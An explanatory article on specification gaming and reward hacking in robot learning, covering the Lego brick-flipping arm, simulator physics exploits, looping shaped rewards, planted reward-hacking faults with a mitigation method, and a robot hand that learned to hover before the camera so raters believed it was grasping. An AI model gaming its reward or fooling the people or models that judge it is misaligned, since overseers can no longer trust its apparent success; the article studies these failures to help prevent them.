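# Specification gaming in robot learning, and why the known cases come from simulation and the laboratory

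## What is specification gaming in a robot?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined it this way in *Specification gaming* (2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind. They compared it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. They had by then collected around 60 examples from artificial agents.

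In robotics, specification gaming appears when engineers train a controller to maximise a number that stands in for the task. If the number doesn't fully match the task, a robot can increase it without doing the task. Much of the technical literature calls nearly the same thing "reward hacking".

### How a robot arm comes to do a task

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm the task of stacking a red Lego Duplo brick on a blue one at a table. The simulation copied the Jaco, a commercial arm with six joints and three fingers.

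An engineer could write down the whole behaviour: find the red brick, move the hand above it along a planned path, close the fingers, lift, carry, lower, and let go. An engineered controller is one whose behaviour people wrote down as equations, rules or planned motions. It may contain mistakes, but no part of it searches for another way to do the job.

The alternative is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In the Lego experiment, the policy was a neural network. Its input was a list of numbers giving the angle and speed of each of the nine joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. Its output was nine velocities, one for each joint, updated every 50 milliseconds. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

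Reinforcement learning trains such a policy by trial and error. After every step a small program, the reward function, returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the expected total rises. Written out, the quantity to maximise is

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r is the reward at each step, E is the average over many attempts, and γ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for a little less. To find out what earns reward, the algorithm adds random noise to the policy's actions, so that the arm tries motions it would not otherwise make. Nothing else in the process describes stacking. As far as training is concerned, the reward is the task.

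Imitation learning uses no reward. People record demonstrations, for instance by steering the arm through the task, and training fits the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. Researchers also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations to get a simulated arm through the long early period of learning to stack blocks, when random motion produces no reward.

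A simulator is a program that computes how the arm and the bricks would move. Learning by trial and error takes many trials. Popov and colleagues' policies needed just under ten million steps to learn the full task, which the researchers estimated would take less than ten hours on 16 physical robots working at once. Using a simulator costs less. It also provides the exact position of every brick, which would take extra instruments to measure on a physical table, so a reward function in simulation can be based on any point of any object.

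### The Lego case

The plainest reward for this task is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. Popov and colleagues tried it and the arm learned nothing, because random motion practically never produces a grasp followed by a stack. They therefore added partial payments for progress, a technique called reward shaping:

- 0.125 when the fingertips are inside a small box around the red brick
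- 0.25 when the red brick is at least 3 cm above the table
- 1 when the red brick is on the blue one

The fullest version added amounts that rise smoothly as the hand nears the red brick and as the held brick nears its destination.

The 3 cm rule was a stand-in for grasping, based on the assumption that a brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it. The program has to measure the height at a particular point on the brick. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues found the arm flipping the brick over, because the grasping reward was "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues say this point was on the bottom face.

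When the brick stands upright on the table, its bottom face is at height 0 and the arm gets no grasp reward. When the brick is upside down, that face is as high above the table as the brick is tall, although the arm has not lifted the brick. The arm could therefore get the grasp reward without grasping anything. Popov and colleagues do not give the brick's dimensions, so it is unclear whether the face cleared 3 cm while the brick lay upside down or only while it was turning over.

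The grasp reward was a fixed 0.25 whenever the brick's bottom face was above a threshold height, though Krakovna and colleagues' description of a reward for the height of that face can suggest that it kept rising with height. Extra height added nothing, which is why the arm did not raise the brick further, for example by balancing it upside down on the blue one. Flipping the brick was the easy way to get its bottom face above the threshold.

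If the upturned brick clears the threshold at rest, and we ignore the discount, an arm that flips the brick by step 20 and then does nothing collects 0.25 on each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. Hovering beside the brick for the whole attempt earns at most 18.75. An arm that completes the stack by step 50 collects 1 on each of the last 100 steps, or 100 in total. Flipping therefore earns more than hovering but far less than stacking, and an arm that could already stack would gain nothing by flipping. But training starts from the policy's current behavior, and random noise is more likely to produce a shove that tips the brick than the chain of precise movements needed to stack it.

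Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that many recorded cases are not the best available behaviour even by the faulty score. A stronger algorithm might have learned to stack instead of flipping. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

Krakovna and colleagues name two conditions missing from the height rule. With them, the description of a finished stack becomes:

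- the red brick's bottom face is more than 3 cm above the table (the original rule)
- the red brick's top face is higher than its bottom face
- the red brick's bottom face lines up with the blue brick's top face, within a small tolerance in all three directions

A flipped brick fails the second condition, and a brick held in mid-air fails the third. The third condition makes the original rule redundant, because the height of the blue brick fixes the height of the red one. Popov and colleagues published a similar test for a stack. It requires a point on the red brick to lie within a small box around its proper place above the blue one. The box turns with the blue brick because that brick is free to move.

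The fault was in the reward for grasping. One fix would be to measure the height of the brick's lowest point, which stays on the table when the brick turns over. That would not have prevented two other failures that Popov and colleagues encountered. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

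One more general remedy for bad shaping is to make the partial rewards "potential-based". Krakovna and colleagues note that partial rewards can otherwise change which behaviour is best. A potential is a value Φ that the designer assigns to every situation, and the reward for moving from one situation to the next is γΦ(next) − Φ(now). Lifting the brick then produces a reward, lowering it cancels that reward, and holding it aloft for a hundred steps adds nothing.

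Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without rewards for partial progress. They started practice attempts at random points along successful runs by a controller they had already trained, so the arm often started close to finishing. The plain 1-or-0 reward was then enough, and learning took about a million steps. This method requires a person or an earlier policy that can already do the task.

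### More than the reward

Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to cover the main reward, any auxiliary rewards, such as one for grasping, and the choice of training environment. A designer who trains an arm in simulation has in effect specified that the simulated physics is good enough for the purpose. If it is not, the specification is wrong even when the reward function is exactly right. Simulator exploits (behaviour that earns reward through an error in simulated physics) therefore count as specification gaming. A reward model, a trained model that scores the robot's behaviour, is also part of the specification.

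### Three tests for a case

People tell stories about misbehaving robots loosely, and many of the stories concern something else. Three questions sort them:

1. Did training optimise a score?
2. Did the behaviour score well?
3. Did it miss the intended outcome?

A behaviour is specification gaming only if the answer to all of these questions is yes. The score is the one the designers built, including its faults, and optimisation must have produced the behaviour. The intended outcome is usually clear from what the designers wrote. For the flipped brick, every answer is yes.

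In a competence failure, the objective is right but the robot cannot achieve it. Popov and colleagues tested their finished stacking policy from 1,000 random starting positions, and it succeeded from 95.5% of them. They do not describe the other 45 attempts individually, but an arm that fails to stack misses by far the largest reward. The score reflected the failure, so the answer to the second question is no. Most robot failures, from dropped parts to missed grasps, are of this kind, and they call for better training or hardware because rewriting the objective would not help.

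Accidents during exploration also fail on the second question, for a different reason. Suppose noise in the arm's actions makes the hand knock the red brick off the table. Training was optimising a score, but it had not selected this motion for its reward, and the motion earned none. The finished policy, run without the noise, need never repeat it. An accident can become gaming, though, if it earns reward and training reinforces it. The first flip of the brick was presumably also an accident, but it happened to earn 0.25, and training then made flipping more likely.

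Goal misgeneralisation is the failure easiest to confuse with specification gaming, because the robot looks skilful and purposeful while doing the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a case where, in a new situation, a system is still capable of the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. According to the paper, specification gaming involves incorrect feedback during training, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the feedback was correct but consistent with more than one goal.

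The standard illustration is a video-game experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past obstacles to the right-hand end as capably as before and generally ignored the coin. The reward was still for reaching the coin, so this behaviour scored badly. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

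*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with physical robots. The researchers tested two vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. In each of six tabletop scenes, they changed only the instruction, so that it named a different object that was visible and within reach. The robots still picked up the object from the original instruction in 74.2% of trials with one model and 90.8% with the other. They picked up the newly named object in 5.8% and 3.3% of trials, respectively. In this wrong-object failure, the robot performs the requested action on an object other than the one named.

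Jiang and colleagues trace this failure to robot datasets that repeatedly pair a scene with one target, so that a policy can work out what to do from the scene alone. The new instruction did affect the network's internal activity, since a simple statistical readout could recover the newly named object from it, but the instruction rarely determined what the hand did. The pattern fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation well. It is not specification gaming, because the policies learned by imitation and had no reward to maximise.

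*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a smaller example with the same structure. A policy called Being-H0.5 often took the upper of two objects whatever the instruction. It succeeded 100% of the time when the instruction said "top" and 95% when it said "red" and the red object was on top, but did badly when the instruction said "bottom" or "blue". An evaluation that included only the favourable arrangements would have made the policy appear to understand its instructions.

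A policy trained by imitation can act oddly without pursuing a goal. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a simulated arm told to fetch a bottle of salad dressing closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle used to stand, and it made nearly the same motions when the instruction was a string of random letters. That looks more like a memorised movement than an attempt to reach a goal. The likely reason, given in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), is that the training data pair every input with a demonstrated action, so the policy outputs an action for every input, including an empty or corrupted instruction.

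| What the arm does | Did training optimise a score? | Did the behaviour score well? | Did it miss the intended outcome? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the red brick | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specification gaming |
| Tries to stack and fails | Yes | No | Yes | Competence failure |
| Knocks the brick away during random trials | Yes | No | Yes | Exploration accident |
| Picks up the scene's usual object instead of the one named | No reward | Nothing to earn | Yes | Goal misgeneralisation |

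In the broad sense of "specification", which includes the training environment, always putting the coin at the end of the level is a mistake in the specification, so goal misgeneralisation begins to look like a kind of gaming. The second question distinguishes the two. It is gaming when an error in the environment, such as a fault in simulated physics, causes the wrong behaviour to earn reward. It is goal misgeneralisation when the environment was merely too narrow to show that the behaviour was wrong, and the behaviour would earn little reward if anyone scored it in the new situation.

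### Welcome surprises

The third question requires judgement. Engineers use reinforcement learning partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Both solutions were unexpected ways of achieving the stated goal, but in Go the goal was to win, which is what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

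Whether a behavior counts as specification gaming can also depend on who is judging it. They argue that a loophole is a good sign for a researcher comparing learning algorithms, since the algorithm found a new way to get a high score. It is a problem for someone who needs the bricks stacked. Skalse and colleagues mention a case that could be judged either way, a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The cartwheel is a discovery if the aim was speed across a simulated floor, but it is gaming if the aim was a gait for a machine with legs.

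Formal definitions still require this judgement, but at a different point. Skalse and colleagues compare two scores, a proxy used in training and a true reward that captures what the designer wants. They call the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Unhackable pairs are rare. If the robot may choose among all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair is unhackable only when one of the two scores is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

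That result concerns what could go wrong with a score, not whether a particular robot has gamed one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold for deciding the latter. A policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a car. For the Lego arm, the answer depends on the base. The arm that flips the brick is not reward hacking if the base is an untrained arm, since that practically never stacks anything either, but it is if the base is a person steering the arm by hand.

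## What have simulated robots done to earn reward without doing the task?

The arm that flipped its Lego brick had a badly measured reward. Other simulated robots have scored well by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, or by doing something their designers never thought to rule out. Many of the older cases come from digital evolution, in which a program tests a population of designs, gives each one a score called its fitness, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. Fitness has the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. Digital evolution often changes the robot's body as well as its controller, which allows more ways to raise the score.

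*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results, written with the researchers who obtained them. Researchers usually fix the faults behind such results without publishing them, so the collection is unusually informative about how people noticed each fault and what they did about it.

### Errors in simulated physics

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it calculates the forces on every part of the robot, then moves the parts as if those forces would stay constant until the next step. The result is always slightly wrong, and the error grows with the length of the step and the speed of the motion.

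In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. When he tried to evolve swimming, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's use of Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion step by step. The method worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when a part moved fast.

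A textbook case shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a body part swings to and fro like a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω. The plainest form of Euler's method, with a step of length h, computes

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

The energy of the swing is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting in the new values gives

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²),

so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω², although nothing has pushed the part. With a step of 10 milliseconds, a part that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step. One that swings ten times a second gains about 39% per step. These figures are an illustration and do not describe Sims's simulator, but they show how a fast twitch can produce energy that a slow stroke does not.

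When Sims selected for jumping, a separate fault in the code that detected collisions and computed the response to them let creatures shoot into the air by bringing the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. After Sims fixed both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered another source of free energy in 2013, while evolving soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by the robot's size, with shorter steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator ran in long steps. Between steps, the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground. The simulator pushed them out again, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

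These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Suppose a foot is moving down at 5 metres per second, the time step is 10 milliseconds, and the simulator treats floor contact as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre.

1. At one step the foot is just above the floor. The simulator finds no contact, so the floor exerts no force.
2. The simulator moves the foot by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 metres. The foot is now 5 cm inside the floor and still moving at full speed.
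3. The simulator detects the overlap and treats it as a spring compressed by 5 cm. Such a spring holds ½ × 10,000 × 0.05² = 12.5 joules.
4. The spring pushes the foot out and those 12.5 joules go into its motion.

A real foot would have slowed down as it compressed the floor, and the rebound could have returned no more energy than the foot had lost. The simulated foot lost no energy in compressing the floor, so the rebound added to the energy it already had. If the foot has a mass of 1 kg, it arrives with 12.5 joules and leaves with 25, and its speed rises from 5 to about 7 metres per second in one contact.

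In general the free energy is at most ½k(vh)², where k is the stiffness of the spring, v the speed of the foot and h the time step. Cutting the step to 1 millisecond reduces this maximum a hundredfold, to 0.125 joules. A robot that shed cells to get a longer step could therefore gain much more energy. Cheney and colleagues responded by increasing the damping at ground contact, which absorbs some of the returned energy. They also set a larger minimum body size and changed the rule for choosing the step.

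In *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by Code Bullet, a simulated walker was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list compiled by Krakovna and her colleagues, one leg had passed into the other in the physics engine Box2D, and "phantom forces" moved the body. These forces probably arise because the engine keeps pushing the overlapping parts apart while the walker's joints hold them together.

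Some physics errors come from numerical overflow rather than from contact or step length. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Lower forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot earned a better score. Feldt had expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The software was producing a force too large for the computer to store, which rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score. The list includes a similar overflow from 2021 involving Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner rewarded for forward speed.

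Some robots plan with a learned model instead of a simulator. A neural network predicts the result of each sequence of actions, and the robot chooses the sequence with the best predicted result. According to an entry that the list takes from a 2017 paper by Mishra and colleagues, such planners tend to choose plans that pass through the situations that the network predicts least accurately, so the plans look excellent but are unrealistic. The fault is the same as in Cheney's simulator, except that the network learned the faulty rule instead of a person writing it.

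### Faults in the reward formula

A robot can also game its score while obeying simulated physics. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls. Some creatures added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed the fault by giving each body time to collapse before he measured its motion. The fault reappeared in 2018, when David Ha let a reinforcement learning agent alter its own body. The agent grew extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forward.

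Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well while standing still, because its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, which closed this loophole but opened another.

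Some of the new creatures were very tall, and their jumping scores were nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them move, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the pole turned over. A longer pole made the foot go higher.

The most closely analysed faults come from reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reproduces their account, in which the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Krakovna's list describes the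 bicycle as circling the goal, which does not match the original account.

On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres nearer to any goal outside the circle and then takes it 60 metres further away. The agent earns reward for moving nearer and loses none for moving away, so it can earn the same reward again on every lap, whereas riding straight to the goal earns the reward for each metre only once.

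Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that several well-known bugs in reward shaping come from rewards that do not have the potential-based form γΦ(next) − Φ(now). Adding a reward that does have this form to the task's own reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that the terms cancel along any route. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and the two terms in Φ(s₁) disappear. After T steps the total is

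γᵀΦ(sT) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, discounting shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the robot started, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The bicycle's reward breaks this condition because going round a loop earns a positive total. Without discounting, a potential-based reward must add up to zero over any route that ends where it began. Klassen works through a small version in which a bicycle moves along a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from one position to the next toward the goal.

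| Move between positions | No shaping | Bonus for moving forward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus, riding from the far end to the goal earns a total of 106. Shuttling between two positions earns 1 for every two moves and can continue indefinitely, so after a little more than 200 moves it has earned more than the direct route. The potential-based version assigns the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9. The same bonus is added when the bicycle moves forward and subtracted when it moves back, so shuttling loses exactly as much reward as it did without shaping.

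This guarantee protects whatever task reward the designer started with, even a flawed one, so it would not have helped Krcah, whose basic measure of a jump was wrong. It also applies only to the best possible policy, and training may settle on a worse one.

The list credits Ng and colleagues with a related case. A designer rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and the robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This loop of making and breaking contact accumulated reward because each new touch added some and separation didn't subtract any. With a potential-based reward, the robot would have lost the reward for each touch when it broke contact.

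In a 2017 experiment that the list attributes to Otoro, a four-legged robot had to carry a ball on its back. Evolution produced a controller that let the ball drop into a leg joint and then wiggled across the floor with the ball wedged there. The ball never fell to the ground, which suggests that the score depended on keeping it off the floor. That is easier to check than whether the robot is balancing the ball. In a 2018 Unity project, a simulated pancake-making robot earned a higher score the longer the pancake stayed off the ground, and it learned to throw the pancake as high as possible.

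Even a reward formula whose terms each look sensible can have this problem. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, trains small wheeled robots called Jetbots to drive in a commanded direction. The reward multiplies two numbers. One is positive when the robot drives forwards and negative when it reverses, and the other is positive when it faces the commanded direction and negative when it faces away. A robot that reverses in the commanded direction also earns a positive reward, because both numbers are negative. The robots learned to reverse whenever the command pointed behind them.

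Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on the purpose. The tutorial notes that reversing may be acceptable. It would be a fault on a robot whose camera faces forwards, since the robot could not see where it was going. A designer could prevent it by replacing the second number with one that is never negative.

### What designers took for granted

A robot arm in OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated training tasks, was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table. It got the block there by moving the table. Chopra, a Gym user, reported the case in 2018 as an issue on the software's GitHub page, which is the source for the entry in Krakovna's list.

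The reward in this task accurately measured the block's position, and the block did reach its target. The designers had evidently assumed that the table would stay still, so the reward had no term for the table. This assumption is so natural that someone giving a person the same instruction would never mention it.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits count as specification gaming too. The designer of the sliding walker assumed that solid legs cannot pass through each other, which was false in that simulator. They consider the bug incidental and think the real problem is that the robot's training relied on an unchecked assumption. They give the example of a traffic-routing system whose designers wrongly assume that the road network's software has no security holes. Their point about how such faults arise is fair, but it does not show that the walker's trick would work on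 a physical machine.

Other cases are harder to classify. Ecarlat and colleagues evolved controllers for a robot arm that moved a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm hit the box in a way that forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them, and could then carry it almost anywhere. The arm did well at the scored task but defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to see what it could do without grasping. Krakovna lists the case as specification gaming for that reason.

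In a simulation by Antoine Cully and colleagues, a six-legged robot found an unexpected way to walk that served the researchers' aim. They wanted many different gaits so that the robot could keep walking after damage, and they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. One combination required that no foot ever touch the ground, which the researchers thought impossible. The search found a solution in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues treat this as a legitimate solution; a gait that needs no feet is useful to a robot that may lose some.

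A strange motion may also reveal a broken simulator. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 to a point in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they saw it slowly turn its elbow away from the target and whip it back, so that inertia swung the whole arm round. The change had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached the target, so this was not gaming, but the researchers found the bug only because they looked at the motion as well as the score.

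### Faults that researchers planted

Most of these cases surprised the people who ran the experiment. Researchers now also build the faults in deliberately, so that they can test remedies. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, altered three standard simulated robots:

- Reacher, a robot arm, received a one-time bonus of 50 if it spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region, as if it had pressed a hidden button.
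- Ant, a walking robot, received a bonus when it moved forward with high contact forces, to imitate a motion sensor that gives false readings under hard impacts.
- Half-Cheetah received a bonus when its front end was low and its speed high, to imitate the failure of a camera-based speed sensor.

The researchers left these bonuses out when they measured true performance. Random motion was unlikely to trigger any of them, but TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to exploit them in all three robots.

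As a remedy, a program checks each new experience before the robot learns from it. The program trains one copy of the current policy with the experience and another without it, then estimates how well each would do by the standards the robot has learned so far. If the copy trained with the experience has the worse estimate, the program discards the experience. Across ten repetitions of each task, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. The program needs some early data free of exploits to learn what normal reward looks like. For these three robots, data from random motion was enough.

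The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm will find a fault that earns reward even when random motion seldom reaches it. It can't show how often engineers make such faults by accident, because the researchers added these deliberately. Unlike a floor that adds energy, the two sensor failures are the kind of error a physical robot could encounter.

### Counting the recorded cases

Krakovna and colleagues built their list by merging earlier lists and inviting submissions through an online form. A version that postdates their 2020 article has 62 entries, the most recent from 2021. Most concern video games or other software without a body. The count below includes entries in which a learned or evolved controller moved a robot, vehicle or jointed creature, but excludes video game characters.

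| Where the robot was | Entries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 16 | Six kinds of evolved creature (twitching, clapping, falling, pole-vaulting, sinking into the floor, crossing legs); a creature meant to cling to a ceiling; the bicycle; the arm that moved the table; the Lego arm; Half-Cheetah; the long-legged walker; the ball carrier; the pancake robot; a running model of the human body; a hand that misled a human judge |
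| Physical | 2 | A line-following robot; a robot vacuum cleaner |
| Entry does not specify | 3 | The disabled gripper; the soccer robot; an arm scored by a trained image classifier |

Of the 62 entries, 21 concern robots, and at least 16 of those were in simulation. A looser definition of a robot would add a few borderline cases, all simulated, such as Feldt's aircraft brake and some video-game robots that wiggled up walls instead of walking around them. The count excludes two entries about physical electronic circuits that people designed with evolutionary algorithms, because the circuits are not robots.

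These numbers cannot show how often robots game their objectives, because nobody has counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The count of known cases is also unreliable. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which favours entertaining cases over typical ones. They also report that most such stories circulate only by word of mouth, so many cases must be missing.

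The lists also overlap. Krakovna's list credits Lehman and colleagues for six of its 21 robot entries, so a creature's appearance in both lists is not independent confirmation. Some entries are second-hand summaries, which can change details, as the bicycle case shows. For others, the source is a video, a software bug report or, for the vacuum cleaner, a single Twitter post.

Gaming may be as common on physical robots as in simulation, even though the simulated cases outnumber the physical ones 16 to 2. Researchers do much of their trial-and-error training in simulation because it is cheap. If eight out of every nine training runs took place there, equal rates of gaming in both settings would produce this split. Simulated cases are also easier to share, since anyone with the program can replay the motion and look for the fault.

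## How can a policy fool the camera or the model that judges it?

One of the simulated robots in Krakovna's list, a robot hand, was trained on human judgments instead of a written reward formula. People watched short clips of the hand trying to grasp an object and said which clip looked better. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

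### A reward learned from human judgements

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed the training method for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or describe in a formula, such as a backflip. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in a simulator. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward, and a neural network, the reward model, supplies that reward.
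2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Another algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements collected so far.

The fit works like a chess rating. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

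exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. If people choose each clip half the time, the best fit is R₁ = R₂.

This probably explains why the hand learned to hover instead of grasp. Raters who cannot tell hovering from grasping will choose each about equally often, so the reward model learns to give both the same reward. Hovering is much easier to learn, because the hand doesn't need to touch, grip or lift the object.

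A single viewpoint makes the mistake likely. A camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. A point X metres to the side and Z metres away appears in the picture at a position proportional to X/Z, so all points on a straight line from the lens appear at the same spot. If the object is 1 metre from the camera, a hand 10 cm to one side is plainly beside it, but a hand 10 cm in front covers it and looks only about 11% larger than it would at the object's distance. The raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, which leaves little time to notice such a difference.

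In their DeepMind article, Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the human feedback. The reward model scores the robot's observations and actions, and only the human rater relies on the video clip. Even a reward model given the hand's exact position would therefore learn the rater's error.

The procedure for fitting the reward model assumes a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This accounts for occasional slips, but not for an illusion that affects every rater in the same way. Christiano and colleagues found that having raters judge new clips as the policy changes prevents it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This works only when raters can see the weakness, and a rater who mistakes hovering for grasping will make the same mistake in the next clip.

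OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The learning method stayed the same.

### Models in place of raters

The backflip needed about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. But someone has to judge again for every new task, so researchers have looked for an automatic substitute. One candidate is a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. An engineer can ask it how close a robot is to finishing a task and use the answer as the reward.

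Such a model can make the same mistake about depth. In 2025, students at Stanford University trained a simulated arm to bring its tip to a red target while a vision-language model scored the camera images. About 80% of the arm's final positions clustered along the camera's line of sight. Most of the effect disappeared when the students varied the camera position at random during training, because a tip in front of or behind the target lines up with it from one angle but not from others. This was a course project on one simple task, and the students doubted the remedy would work in many other cases.

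General-purpose models are also imprecise judges of robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot videos. Each model scored the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and people had checked the reference scores.

The paper also introduces two models, both called RoboReward, trained on 45,072 examples. Most recorded robot data shows successes, so the training data includes failures made from successful videos. Some videos are cut short, and others are paired with an instruction that the robot did not carry out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might come with the instruction to clean the pot.

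The larger RoboReward model was wrong by an average of 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best general model, and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics. But on videos of one two-armed robot, RoboReward's average error was 1.394 points.

Lee and colleagues then used RoboReward to train a physical arm. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the reward. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with human rewards. Each figure comes from 20 trials. These results are encouraging, but we can't tell from a success rate what the arm did when it failed.

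*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model of the same name, which learns from comparisons as well as marks. The researchers trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For each frame of a video, it estimates how much of the task is complete and the probability that the robot has succeeded. They also trained it to pick which of two videos fulfilled an instruction better, which let them use failed attempts that nobody had marked.

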